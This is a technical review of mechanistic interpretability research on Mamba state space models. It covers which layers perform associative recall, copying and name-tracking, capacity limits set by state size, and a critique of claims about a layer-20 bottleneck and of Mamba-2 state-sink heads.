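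Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends on attention layers and not at all on recurrent ones. Their ablation supports only the claim that attention is necessary, because removing attention would also reduce the score to zero if retrieval needed both kinds of layer. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that retrieval in hybrids does use both, with linear attention (a type of recurrent layer closely related to Mamba-2) building the query that determines what to look for and ordinary attention performing the look-up.

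One of Michalak and Abreu's own results also suggests a shared process. When they switched off attention in RecurrentGemma-2B while the model read the prompt and switched it back on while the model wrote the answer, the score rose from 50.3 to 68.8 per cent. The score was 3.7 per cent when attention could see everything except the target sentence during the answer. Attention therefore has to do the final look-up, but the recurrent layers can prepare the text for that look-up without attention.

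Hybrids can also show concentration because their designers built it in. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026), researchers kept the 20 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B that mattered most for retrieval and converted the other 492 into SSM heads. In the resulting model, 11 of the 20 attention heads were critical, meaning that accuracy fell below 70 per cent without them. Only 5 of the 492 SSM heads were critical. The result shows that retrieval stays in the retained heads, but the researchers had selected those heads for their role in retrieval.

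The hybrids are therefore indirect evidence at best about pure Mamba models. They suggest that the final look-up is the step a fixed-size memory handles worst, but they don't show where a model without attention does that step. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) hints at how pure models may differ from hybrids. When its researchers steered models one layer at a time, the attention layers dominated in two hybrids, while in the pure Mamba-1.4B the middle layers played a significant part in recalling stored knowledge.

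### The missing test in Mamba-370m

Testing whether copying and IOI share a bottleneck requires running the same experiments on both tasks in one model. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso have already run the IOI experiments on Mamba-370m, whose 48 layers they number from 0 to 47. The copying experiments would need only small changes to their method.

The prompt would be a sequence of random tokens followed by the beginning of the same sequence. If the sequence has 32 tokens and the prompt repeats the first 19, the model should predict the twentieth. In the corrupted prompt, a different random token replaces the twentieth token in the first copy, which changes only the right answer. The normalized logit difference between the two answers works as it does for IOI.

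With random tokens, the model can't guess the answer from its general knowledge of language, but the test may cover only one kind of copying. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that transformers have separate heads for copying individual tokens and for copying whole words or concepts. Without the token-level heads, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. Mamba may have a similar division, and the names in IOI are meaningful words. A second set of prompts made of random first names would help separate the effect of the task from the effect of the vocabulary.

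The first experiment would corrupt the convolution inputs of one layer at a time, at all positions. As with IOI, this also disturbs how the layer processes the replaced token at its own position, which could make layer 0 look like a bottleneck when it isn't one.

A second patch would avoid this problem. At the boundary between the two copies, the experimenter would replace a layer's SSM state and the last three inputs to its convolution with those from the corrupted run. Both prompts contain the same tokens after the boundary, and these states and inputs hold all the information the model retains about the first copy, so replacing them in all 48 layers must produce exactly the corrupted answer. Replacing them in one layer shows how much the answer depends on the information that layer carries across the boundary, without changing the layer's earlier processing of the token.

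The next step is to search for a minimal cross-talk set. Mamba-370m may copy random tokens less reliably than it completes IOI prompts, so 90 per cent of the intact model's accuracy would be a fairer target than the fixed 0.9 used for IOI. Repeating the search with each chosen layer excluded would show whether another layer can take its place.

All of this should be done at several lengths, for instance with copies of 8 to 128 tokens. In a plain repeated sequence, a longer copy means both a greater distance and more pairs to remember. Filler made of one repeated token, placed between the copies, would increase the distance while adding few new pairs. In a similar test, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary transformers with 1.7 billion parameters copied less well as the distance grew. At a length of 128, they had 13 to 15 active induction heads, so copying need not depend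 on a single component even in models that have attention.

The possible outcomes can be stated in advance:

| Result in Mamba-370m | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Corrupting layer 39 alone brings the score near 0 at every length, and every minimal set contains it | Copying and IOI share a bottleneck |
| Another layer has this effect, and corrupting layer 39 leaves the score near 1 | Copying has a different single site |
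| Two layers each bring the score near 0, and restoring either one alone is not enough | The layers work in series, as in gathering and aggregating |
| No layer has a large effect alone, and accuracy recovers gradually as layers are restored | Copying is spread across depth |
| No layer has a large effect alone, but restoring any one of several recovers most of the accuracy | Several layers can each do the job |

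Even if layer 39 proves critical for both tasks, they could depend on different channels within it. One group might carry names and another arbitrary tokens. Patching only the channels that matter most for IOI and measuring the effect on copying would show how much the two sets of channels overlap.

The result from Mamba-130m gives some reason to expect a different layer. Its layer 17 is the eighteenth of 24, which is the same relative depth as layer 35 in Mamba-370m. Layer 15 is another candidate, since it may help detect repeated names in IOI, as induction heads do in GPT-2 small. If layer 15 also proved important for copying, that would suggest that Mamba-370m uses the same matching operation in both tasks, and that layer 39 has a more specific role in IOI.

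Before anyone relies on the outcome, the same code should reproduce the two known results, layer 39 for IOI in Mamba-370m and layer 17 for copying in Mamba-130m. The Mamba-130m run could also check whether layer 12 begins to contribute at 64 tokens. If it does, a test on only short sequences could find one layer and miss the others that copying needs over longer distances.

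## Recall in small models trained from scratch, and the limit set by state size

A pretrained language model does many things at once, so it is hard to tell what a layer would do if recall were the only task. Small models trained only on recall avoid this problem. Researchers can also train hundreds of them with different widths, depths and components, and check whether retrieval occurs in the same layer each time.

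### Which layer retrieves the value

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* trained small models on associative recall. Each prompt lists 32 key-value pairs, followed by a divider and one of the keys, and the model should return that key's value. With only four pairs, for example, "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" followed by "C" should give "3". The vocabulary has 8,192 tokens, and keys and values come from separate parts of it. The models have two layers, numbered 0 and 1, and learned from about 100,000 examples. The researchers trained each architecture at five widths (the length of the residual stream vector) with a range of learning rates, then analysed the best model at each width.

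They replaced the queried key where it appears in the list, so the list no longer linked "C" to "3". They then restored the original vector entering layer 1 at a single token position. That vector includes everything layer 0 has added, so the position where restoring it recovers the correct answer shows how much of the recall layer 0 had already done.

If restoring the key's position recovers the answer, layer 0 has left the key's information in place, and layer 1 does the retrieval. If restoring the value's position recovers it, layer 0 has attached the key to the value, and layer 1 retrieves the pair, as in two-layer induction in transformers. If restoring the query's position recovers it, layer 0 has already moved the answer to the end of the prompt.

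The table gives the probability of the right value in Mamba, in per cent:

| Width | Intact prompt | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 6.5 |
| 32 | 74.4 | 3.2 | 70.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 64 | 79.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 79.4 |
| 128 | 88.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 88.7 |
| 256 | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |

At width 256, corrupting the key lowers the probability from 90.3 to 4.9 per cent, close to the 3.1 per cent expected from a random guess among the 32 values. Restoring the query's position brings it back to 90.3 per cent, while restoring the key or the value has almost no effect. Layer 0 has therefore finished the retrieval before layer 1 begins. In a transformer of the same width, only restoring the value helps, returning the probability to 100 per cent.

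In the model of width 32, however, the answer returns when the researchers restore the key's position, so layer 1 does the retrieval. The width probably isn't the cause, since the narrower and wider models all use layer 0. The difference more likely depends on the individual training run, including its learning rate. Likewise, in a second Mamba-370m trained from a different random start, another layer might play the role of layer 39.

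Adding layers did little to improve recall. At width 256, a one-layer Mamba answered 96.25 per cent of the prompts correctly, and a two-layer model answered 91.25 per cent correctly. In three-layer models, retrieval usually happened in layer 0 and sometimes in the last layer, but never in the middle one.

### Linking and retrieving inside one layer

The paper at first calls Mamba's method "direct retrieval", because the patches between layers revealed no intermediate step at the value's position.

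Recall still requires the model to link each key to its value. To find where this happens, the researchers restored the output of the short convolution at one position at a time. In nine of the ten trained models that could do the task to a meaningful degree, restoring the output of layer 0's convolution at the next key recovered the answer. In the example, this convolution brings information about "C" to the position of "F", two tokens later, where it can also pick up the "3" in between. The SSM then only has to store this combination and retrieve it at the query. In the tenth model, which has width 32 and is probably the exception in the table, layer 1's convolution moves the key to the value.

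The researchers conclude that Mamba does perform induction, because the layer first links the pair and then retrieves it. Their first experiment was valid, but a patch between layers can't detect a step that starts and finishes within one layer.

The number of layers in a circuit therefore also depends partly on what the architecture's designers put in each layer. The same study tested Based, a hybrid that alternates convolution and linear attention layers. Based also links the pair with a convolution and retrieves it with a longer-range component. But those two components are in different layers, so patching shows a two-layer circuit, with the answer restored at the value. Mamba's circuit occupies fewer layers, although the two steps are much the same in both models.

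The researchers then varied the kernel size, which is the number of positions the convolution covers (4 in standard Mamba). Recall failed without the convolution and at size 1, where the convolution reads only the current token, but appeared at size 2.

With a kernel of size 2, the convolution at the next key covers the value but not the key before it. Models with this kernel therefore can't combine the pair at the next key the way the standard models do, and presumably combine it at the value. So the one-token delay, which also occurs in pretrained Mamba models, probably results from training and isn't required for recall.

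Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, show mathematically why two positions are enough. They simplify the layer by removing the gate, the nonlinearities and the fading of the memory. Its convolution places the previous token xₜ₋₁ beside the current token xₜ. The layer writes this pair to memory using the previous token as the address, and reads from memory using the current token as the address. The part of the output that matters is then

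yₜ = sum over all earlier positions s of xₛ (xₛ₋₁ · xₜ)

Suppose every token is a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. The product in brackets is then 1 where the token before position s is the queried key, and 0 everywhere else. The only term left in the sum is the value that followed the key.

Koren and colleagues trained linear models of this kind and checked whether the models had learned the same method. Models that compute the same thing can have different individual weight matrices, so the researchers compared products of matrices that stay the same across equivalent solutions. These products had almost exactly the predicted structure. A layer containing only an SSM and a convolution of size 2 had nearly perfect recall, but it failed completely without the convolution.

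### Whether Mamba needs the convolution

A model that fails to learn a task may still be capable of representing a solution. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, found that Mamba learns recall only within a narrow range of learning rates and scores close to zero outside it. With a carefully tuned learning rate, a one-layer Mamba reached 99 per cent with the convolution and 98 per cent without it. A one-layer transformer scored 2 per cent, or 99 per cent with an added convolution. They conclude that the SSM is the source of Mamba's ability, but they don't show how it links a key to its value without the convolution.

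This conflicts with the complete failure reported in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. That study also tried different learning rates, between 0.00003 and 0.03, but it trained only about 200 models per experiment. Its main experiment covered seven architectures at five widths, which leaves about six learning rates per combination. A search that coarse could miss a narrow range of learning rates that work. The training tasks also differed, since Okpekpe and Orvieto's included several questions about each list and the other study's included only one.

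Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested the same question in one-layer models with a memory of 1,024 numbers. With 32 pairs to remember, a Mamba-2-type layer scored 0.59 with the convolution and 0.15 without it. Trying three learning rates raised the second score only to 0.17, though three rates are too few to rule out a narrow range that works better. Tuning raised the score of another recurrent design, the gated delta rule, from 0.52 to 0.87 without a convolution, so the answer may depend on the recurrence. They also report that every design solved every setting at a larger width, which suggests that the convolution matters most when memory is scarce. Boesch and Wee describe their results as preliminary and not peer reviewed.

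The dispute is about whether Mamba could learn recall without a convolution. Patching inside the layer shows that models with a convolution use it, and all pretrained Mamba models have one.

### Keys and values at varying distances

In associative recall, the value always comes directly after its key, which suits a short convolution. Natural language is less regular. In "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", the model has to connect "chicken" to "John", and other wordings would put more tokens between them.

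*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* introduces a second task, Associative Treecall, in which the distance between related symbols varies. A random grammar generates each text from rules that expand one symbol into up to five others, some of which other rules expand further. The last symbol that a rule produces is the "parent" of the rest. The prompt ends with a symbol from the text, and the model has to name its parent. The grammar can put different amounts of text between the two, so the model can't rely on a fixed offset to find the parent.

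The standard Mamba matched or beat every other architecture on this task at every width. As in the first task, restoring the query or the key mostly recovered the answer, which means that a single layer still did the retrieval.

Removing the convolution revealed the difference. Mamba could still learn Treecall, scoring 93.4 per cent at width 256, but now it recovered the answer mainly when the parent's position, where the value is, was restored. Layer 0 had moved information about the queried symbol to its parent, and layer 1 retrieved the parent from there. Without a convolution, only layer 0's SSM can have carried this information. Models with a convolution of size 1 learned the same solution.

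Mamba can therefore do recall in one layer or in two, depending on what each layer contains. A two-layer model without convolutions should be able to solve the simpler task, ordinary associative recall, in the same way, because the architecture allows layer 0's SSM to carry a key one position forward to its value. The model didn't learn to do this, which suggests a problem with training and supports Okpekpe and Orvieto's interpretation.

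The Treecall scores probably overstate how well the models retrieve. The grammar makes some parents more likely than others, and the vocabulary has only 20 symbols, so a model can learn common pairings and guess. Scores stayed well above zero even after the researchers corrupted the key. Every architecture was much less accurate on pairings that the researchers had kept out of the training data. The transformer of width 256 scored 95.6 per cent on familiar pairings and 68.1 per cent on new ones. Mamba seemed to rely on memorised pairings more than most of the other architectures did.

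### How much text one layer can hold

The SSM state has a fixed size, so there must be a length beyond which one layer can't carry everything. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove a limit for all models with a fixed-size memory. Suppose that a model reads a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of V and then has to repeat it. There are V to the power of L possible strings. Once the model has read the string, its output depends only on the state of its memory. If two strings lead to the same state, the model gives the same output for both, and at least one copy is wrong. The number of strings it can copy therefore can't exceed the number of states:

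probability of a perfect copy ≤ number of possible states / Vᴸ

To keep this ceiling from falling, the memory has to grow in proportion to the length of the string.

The same argument applies to a single layer if no other layer carries any information about the string. One layer's state in Mamba-370m holds 32,768 numbers (2,048 channels of 16). Assume that each number holds one usable bit. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so the layer has room for

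32,768 / 15.6 ≈ 2,100 tokens

The maximum chance of a perfect copy drops abruptly at this point. A perfect copy of 2,099 tokens is still possible in principle, but with 2,100 the chance is at most about 1 in 4,800. The model could still get most of the individual tokens right.

The assumption of one bit per number has a large effect on the result. In their own illustration, Jelassi and colleagues count all 32 bits of each number, which would give this layer room for about 67,000 tokens. A formula from Koren and colleagues points the other way. For their simplified layer, the chance of recalling a value is approximately

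Φ( √(N D / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V) )

Here N is the number of values per channel, D the width of the model, F the number of stored pairs and V the vocabulary size. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula reflects the fact that 50,000 token vectors can't all be at right angles in 1,024 dimensions, so every stored pair adds a little noise when the layer reads out another. Recall fails when the noise outweighs the signal.

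With N = 16, D = 1,024 and V = 50,000, the second square root is 4.65. For 320 pairs the first square root is 6.98, so the predicted recall is Φ(2.33), or 99 per cent. For 740 pairs the two are almost equal, and predicted recall falls to 50 per cent. Storing 320 values in 32,768 numbers uses only 0.15 bits per number. Standard Mamba layers did better than the simplified ones, as if each pair added half as much noise, which would roughly double the number of pairs they could store. In tests with vocabularies of up to 50,000 and as many as 1,000 pairs, recall fell somewhat faster with vocabulary size than the formula predicts. One usable bit per number is therefore probably optimistic for this way of storing pairs.

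Even the lower estimate is far more than IOI requires, since three random names carry at most about 47 bits. State size therefore doesn't explain why layer 39 dominates or why other layers contribute little. The copying tests on Mamba-130m also need little memory, with at most 128 tokens between the two occurrences. At these lengths, copying can pass through a single layer but doesn't have to. Above the limit, one layer can't carry a perfect copy, so either other layers carry the rest or the model makes mistakes, and the calculation doesn't show which.

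Pretrained Mamba models fail to repeat text well before their state is full. Jelassi and colleagues asked Mamba and Pythia models to repeat ordinary text, and the smallest Pythia they tested, with 410 million parameters, did much better than Mamba-2.8b. When they shuffled the words, which makes text harder to compress, Mamba-2.8b failed on every string of 300 tokens. The state across its 64 layers holds over 5 million numbers, which could store more than 300,000 tokens even at one bit per number, so the failure must come from what the model learned to store and read out.

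Another of their experiments shows how much selective storage can help. They trained small models to find a short sequence in a text of up to 30 tokens and output what came next. Mamba did poorly on longer texts when the sequence was given after the text, but handled them perfectly when it was given first, since it could then ignore everything that didn't match. IOI prompts resemble the harder version, but three names are few enough to store.

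### Whether layers share the work when memory is short

Koren and colleagues also trained simplified models with several layers, and found that recall depended on the number of layers multiplied by the number of values per channel. On a version of the task with several queries, the following four models all scored about 38 per cent:

| Layers | Values per channel in each layer | Product |
|---|---|---|
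| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |

A single layer with three values per channel would do much worse than one with twelve. The four-layer model must therefore have used the memory of several layers, which is good evidence that recall can spread across layers when one is too small. For their single-layer experiments, Koren and colleagues report the best of several training runs to find out what a model of a given size can do, so these results don't show how often training finds a solution.

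By the same formula, one layer of the two-layer models in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* had ample room for 32 pairs at width 256, assuming each channel held the usual 16 numbers. Those models could keep recall in layer 0 without running out of room, so the experiment can't show what they would have done with a longer list.

Okpekpe and Orvieto have results that fit less well with the idea of shared memory. They trained Mamba models to copy strings:

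| Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

If every channel holds the same number of values, the 24-layer model has about 45 per cent more total memory than the wider 12-layer model, yet it copies far worse. Adding memory through more layers was evidently less useful than adding it by widening each layer. This would be expected if only a few layers did the copying, but it could also happen because deeper Mamba models are harder to train. Okpekpe and Orvieto did not patch the layers to find out which ones were involved. Their result still makes it doubtful that the simple product rule holds for larger models trained on other tasks.

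### From two layers to forty-eight

The small models are most informative about how a Mamba layer can do recall. The link made by the convolution, usually one token late, appears in both small and pretrained models, which suggests that the architecture tends to produce it.

Small models trained from scratch are much less informative about where recall should be in a language model. They usually put it in layer 0, while in the pretrained Mamba-130m the main retrieval layer is layer 17 of 24. One likely reason is that every key in the synthetic task is a single token with a fixed role, so layer 0 can work directly on the embeddings. A language model may first need to combine the parts of a word, or to work out that a word is a name. It also has to use its layers for everything else that helps it predict text, whereas the small models only had to learn the synthetic task.

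Two layers are also too few to test most of the ways a 48-layer model could spread recall across its layers. Experiments on a two-layer model can show only whether recall depends on one layer or both. Restoring a single position may fully restore recall in these models largely because they have few other places to carry it out.

Treecall is somewhat closer to language. Mamba's two-layer solution without convolutions resembles the gathering and aggregating that Bick and colleagues found in Falcon-Mamba, and the paper suggests a connection. However, Falcon-Mamba has convolutions, and the small Mamba models used two layers only when they lacked a working convolution. The length of the answer options in the Falcon-Mamba test may still be the better explanation.

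It is also uncertain whether the capacity formula carries over from synthetic tasks to language modelling, as Koren and colleagues acknowledge. They tested pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters on lists of random eight-letter keys and five-digit values. Recall fell as the lists grew and the largest model did best, as the formula would suggest, but the smaller models did not consistently rank by size.

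## Bottlenecks inferred from layer statistics, and whether a located site is unique

The experiments described so far start with a task and look for the layers that the model needs for it. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, which Mohan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, starts with layer statistics instead. They computed these for Mamba-130M on ordinary Wikipedia text and found unusual values at layer 20 of the model's 24 layers (numbered from 0). They concluded that this layer is a bottleneck for the whole model. If so, concentration in one layer could be a general property of Mamba and not just of certain tasks.

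### The entropy peak at layer 20

The statistics come from stochastic parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights. It looks for a split in which each input uses only a few components. Mohan and colleagues then used entropy to measure how varied each layer's activity is. Entropy is low when one component accounts for nearly all the activity and high when many contribute equally. Four equally active components have an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. If one of the four accounts for 97 per cent of the activity and the others for 1 per cent each, the entropy is about 0.17.

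The table also gives the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions a layer uses, and the variance of the activity.

| Layers | Entropy | Effective rank | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–18 | 1.04 | 5.85 | 2.0 |
| 19 | 1.02 | 6.25 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 1.19 | 7.59 | 2.63 |
| 21 | 0.92 | 6.49 | 3.59 |
| 22–23 | 0.70 | 6.43 | 11.66 |

The peak at layer 20 is modest. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 1.04 corresponds to about 2.8 equally active components, and 1.19 to about 3.3.

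It is also unclear why a peak should indicate a bottleneck. The paper interprets the peak as varied information being forced through a narrow set of parameters, but high entropy and high effective rank both suggest that the layer uses more of its capacity than its neighbours. The conference slides give the opposite rule, that high entropy means diverse information flow and low entropy means a bottleneck. By that rule, the bottleneck would be in layers 22 and 23.

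The second piece of evidence is an ablation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a model's predicted probabilities move from their original values, and is 0 if they don't move. Mohan and colleagues report a divergence of 813 for layer 20 and 1.0 for layers 19 and 21.

The value of 813 is hard to interpret. If an ablation reduced the model to guessing evenly among its roughly 50,000 tokens, the divergence for one prediction would be at most ln 50,000, or 10.8. Unless 813 is a sum over many predictions, the ablated model would have to assign almost no probability to the tokens that the intact model expects. Yet the paper also reports that the ablation changed only 45 per cent of predictions.

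### The time-step bias

The paper gives the same figure of 813 for ablating a single parameter of layer 20, the time-step bias. A Mamba layer computes each channel's time step as

Δₜ = softplus(bias + a term that depends on the input)

where softplus is a smooth function that is always positive. Mohan and colleagues call the bias in layer 20 a master gate.

If they ablated the bias by setting it to zero, the time step would be about 0.69 wherever the input term is also zero, compared with the 0.01 to 0.1 they report as typical. With A = −1, a time step of 0.05 keeps 95 per cent of the memory from one token to the next, while 0.69 keeps only half. Zeroing the bias could therefore make the layer's memory decay far faster than it ever does in normal use. The damage would then show that the layer needs a sensible time step, which is probably true of many layers.

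Their other evidence for a master gate is also weak. The gradient is about 11 times smaller at layer 20 than in the neighbouring layers, so small changes there hardly affect the loss, as expected of any parameter that has converged in training. They also estimated how much the bias contributes to the output. Their summary gives this as five times the value for layer 19, but the three measurements they list give only 1.7 to 2.1 times.

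They also argue that Mamba can't adapt its time step to the input because the bias is fixed after training, but the input-dependent term still changes the time step at every token.

### Removing and amplifying layer 20

In an appendix, Mohan and colleagues remove the activations of one layer at a time and measure accuracy. In the main text, they test the opposite intervention, steering, which multiplies some of a layer's activations by a constant while the model runs. The table gives both results in per cent. IFEval is a benchmark for following instructions.

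| Layer | Accuracy after removal (63.5 before) | IFEval accuracy after steering (72.5 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 56.5 | 65.0 |
| 19 | 33.0 | 69.0 |
| 20 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| 21 | 32.0 | 59.0 |
| 22 | 8.0 | 61.0 |

Removing layer 20 raised accuracy by 13.5 points, which Mohan and colleagues attribute to the layer restricting the flow of information. This is a different meaning of "bottleneck" from a single site that information must pass through. Layer 20 can't be such a site if the model predicts better without it. Of the five layers in the table, layer 22 is the strongest candidate for being necessary.

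The improvement is also surprising in itself. The accuracy figures seem to come from The Pile, the text Mamba was trained on, yet training did not shrink layer 20's output weights towards zero, even though doing so could have achieved much the same gain.

For the steering, they divided the layer's activity into 768 "subspaces". These are numbered from 0 to 767, like the entries of Mamba-130M's residual stream, so each one appears to be a single coordinate. They zeroed each coordinate in turn and measured next-token accuracy. The 435 whose removal lowered accuracy by more than 2 per cent were multiplied by 5, and another 155 whose removal had little effect were multiplied by 2. Steering therefore changes 590 of the 768 coordinates, or 77 per cent, which is not a narrow channel. The true number may be higher, because the paper's table gives a count of 27 for the most important group but lists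 127 coordinates.

Zeroing the selected coordinates one at a time lowered accuracy, but when Mohan and colleagues zeroed the whole group from which they chose the 590, accuracy rose from 63.5 to 78.0 per cent. Interactions between coordinates might explain this, but the paper does not give enough support for a theory in which multiplying the same activity by 0 and multiplying it by 5 both help.

Steering improved accuracy only slightly on The Pile, where the steering factor was tuned. A factor of 5, the best of the 17 tried, raised accuracy from 47.0 to 48.5 per cent. A factor of 1.5 lowered it to 43.0, although a factor of 1 changes nothing and a factor of 2 gave 47.4. This dip has no obvious cause, so the measurements may vary by more than the 1.5-point gain.

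The benchmark results are larger but inconsistent. For Mamba-130M, the paper reports an average improvement of 23.32 per cent over six benchmarks, but a largest improvement of only 17.5 per cent, on IFEval. An average can't exceed the largest value, though one figure may be relative and the other in percentage points. In the layer comparison, steering layer 20 left IFEval accuracy unchanged at 72.5 per cent, which shows only that layer 20 tolerates amplification better than its neighbours do.

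The average improvement is 8.27 per cent across seven models according to the text, or five according to the abstract on the ICML site. Excluding the cases where steering didn't help raises the average to 23.0 per cent, but those cases are part of the result.

Some individual gains would be worth checking. For example, steering raised Mamba-130M's score for finding a sentence hidden in a 1,000-token text from 84 to 92 per cent. Other scores in the same table suggest problems with the evaluation. Mamba-2 scores 1 per cent on Pathfinder, a yes-or-no task on which guessing gives about 50 per cent. Mamba-130M scores 100 per cent on LongBench v2, a test of long documents, with the inputs cut to 256 tokens.

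### Evidence about facts and copying

Mohan and colleagues also tested whether Mamba keeps factual knowledge in a small part of its activity. When they perturbed the same kind of coordinates they had steered, perplexity rose by 46 to 475 per cent across nine types of fact. In GPT-2 small, perplexity changed much less and fell for seven of the nine. They conclude that Mamba encodes facts in relatively few, overlapping subspaces. However, "few" is misleading because the overlap is so large. In layer 0, the sets of coordinates they associate with different facts share about 745 of the 768 coordinates on average.

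Another of their experiments suggests that function is not concentrated in a few layers. They copied the activity of several candidate circuits from one input into another, and found that no single circuit was sufficient to produce the behaviour. They describe Mamba's computation as distributed and not modular, which is hard to reconcile with one layer controlling it.

Their analysis of induction involves no intervention. They compared Mamba's recurrent states in repeated text and also found that the states grow in size as the repetition continues. From this growth they inferred that Mamba needs longer contexts than a transformer before it can copy. But a memory that adds something at every token can grow without any copying. *Towards Universality* did intervene on Mamba-130M, and found that replacing the memory of layer 17 had a large effect with only eight tokens between the two occurrences.

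### Stable-Mamba and the other model sizes

As a further test, Mohan and colleagues redesigned Mamba to relieve the bottleneck and trained the new model, Stable-Mamba, from scratch. At 130 million parameters, Stable-Mamba averaged 81.7 per cent on the RULER long-context tests, compared with 72.6 per cent for the original. Entropy at layer 20 fell by 22 per cent. The divergence after ablation fell to 52, still far above the 1.8 and 1.0 in the neighbouring layers.

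Stable-Mamba differs from Mamba in seven ways, and the paper acknowledges that limited resources prevented testing each change separately. The model has three SSMs side by side with different rates of forgetting, additional gates and some attention. Attention alone could explain better retrieval, given how much hybrid models depend on it. The paper says the changes add 256 parameters, but its overhead table lists 1.77 million per layer for the new gates alone, and it estimates the computation at 2.8 times the original. Stable-Mamba may do better because it is larger and more capable, regardless of what happens at layer 20.

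The three rates of forgetting might also help for a reason unrelated to one layer. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* attributes poor long-range recall to a bias towards recent tokens. It also finds that token representations become too alike as models get deeper. Das and Zhu, in *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models*, say the cause is that the values controlling memory decay end up in a narrow range. They recommend fixing one part of the state as a permanent memory and another as a very short one. Stable-Mamba's parallel SSMs widen the range of timescales in a similar way.

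Mohan and colleagues report a bottleneck at about the same relative depth in other models, including layer 40 of the 48 in Mamba-370M. That is close to layer 39, which matters for IOI. The two layers are neighbours if they count from 0, as they do for Mamba-130M, and the same layer if they count from 1. The match is poor in the other two models. In Mamba-130M, layer 17 does most of the copying, and the bottleneck at layer 20 contributes much less. In Mamba-2.8B, the slides put the bottleneck at layer 53 of 64, above layers 43 to 48, where information about a subject seems to move. The match in Mamba-370M may be a coincidence, since a statistic that usually peaks late in the network will sometimes peak near a layer that matters for a task.

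No reply to the paper or independent replication appears to have been published. The paper's statistics give little reason to believe that information in Mamba-130M has to pass through layer 20.

### The state sink in Mamba-2

Better-controlled evidence can still fail to single out one site, as Jiang and Zhang found for a different behaviour. Many transformers give much of their attention to the first token of a text, even if that token is uninformative. Researchers call this an attention sink and explain it by the rule that attention weights must add up to one, so unneeded attention has to go somewhere. Mamba has no such rule, but its time step is unusually large at the marker that opens a text and at newlines, which overwrites much of the memory. Jiang and Zhang call this the state sink.

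Each channel has its own time step in the original Mamba, but all the channels of a head share one in Mamba-2, so Jiang and Zhang looked for the heads responsible. They measured how far each head's time-step signal rose above its usual level at four kinds of token: the opening marker, newlines, punctuation and ordinary words after a space. A head counted as a specialist if its signal rose by at least 0.5 at the opening marker and at no other kind of token. For example, a head with rises of 0.9 at the marker and 0.2 at newlines would be a specialist, while one with rises of 0.9 and 0.8 would be a dual head.

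This gave 254 specialists among the 5,120 heads of Mamba-2 2.7B, which has 64 layers. Jiang and Zhang silenced all of them at once and measured how much worse the model predicted the first eight tokens of a text. Silencing the specialists did clearly more damage than silencing any of 30 random sets of the same size, both on Wikipedia text and on a second collection.

Many studies would call the specialists the circuit without further comparison, but Jiang and Zhang also chose a second set of equal size, made up of the heads with the highest activation. Only 13 heads belonged to both sets. In Mamba-2 1.3B, which has 48 layers, each set had 251 heads, and 11 were in both.

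The table shows the damage, in nats, from silencing each set, minus the damage from silencing random sets of the same size. An increase of 1 nat means the probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 2.7. "Opening" refers to the first eight tokens, and "newline" to predicting a newline.

| Model and target | All specialists | All high-activation heads | Shared heads only | Specialists without shared | High-activation without shared |
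|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, opening | +0.81 | +3.22 | +1.02 | −1.11 | +2.01 |
| 1.3B, newline | +1.76 | +8.24 | +1.21 | −1.29 | +3.53 |
| 2.7B, opening | +1.70 | +2.40 | +1.26 | +0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newline | +6.79 | +7.34 | +3.40 | +6.58 | +1.68 |

The high-activation heads passed the same test as the specialists, with effects at least as large. The shared heads can't fully explain this, because when Jiang and Zhang excluded them, at least one set in every row still did more damage than random heads.

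But both sets did so only in the last row. In the 1.3B model, silencing the specialists other than the 11 shared heads did less damage than silencing random heads, so those 11 heads seem to account for most of the specialists' effect. The results support the claim that one selection method can't identify the whole circuit, but they also suggest that a small group of heads matters throughout.

The two sets are also not substitutes for each other, since ablating either one damages the model. Any component the model needs can pass an ablation test, including two that do different parts of the same job.

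### Components that matter only in combination

The dual heads show that a component can matter even if silencing it alone does no harm. In the 2.7B model, silencing only the dual heads improved newline predictions by 0.87 nats. Silencing only the specialists worsened them by 7.50 nats, and silencing both groups worsened them by 9.36. The dual heads therefore became useful once the specialists were gone. Silencing one group at a time would have missed this, just as single-layer ablations can miss compensation in IOI.

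Jiang and Zhang had used the time step to find the specialists, and they also tested whether it made those heads important. They removed the input-dependent part of the time step or replaced the time step with a typical value. In both Mamba-2 models this changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Researchers can therefore use a signal to find important components even when that signal is not what makes them important.

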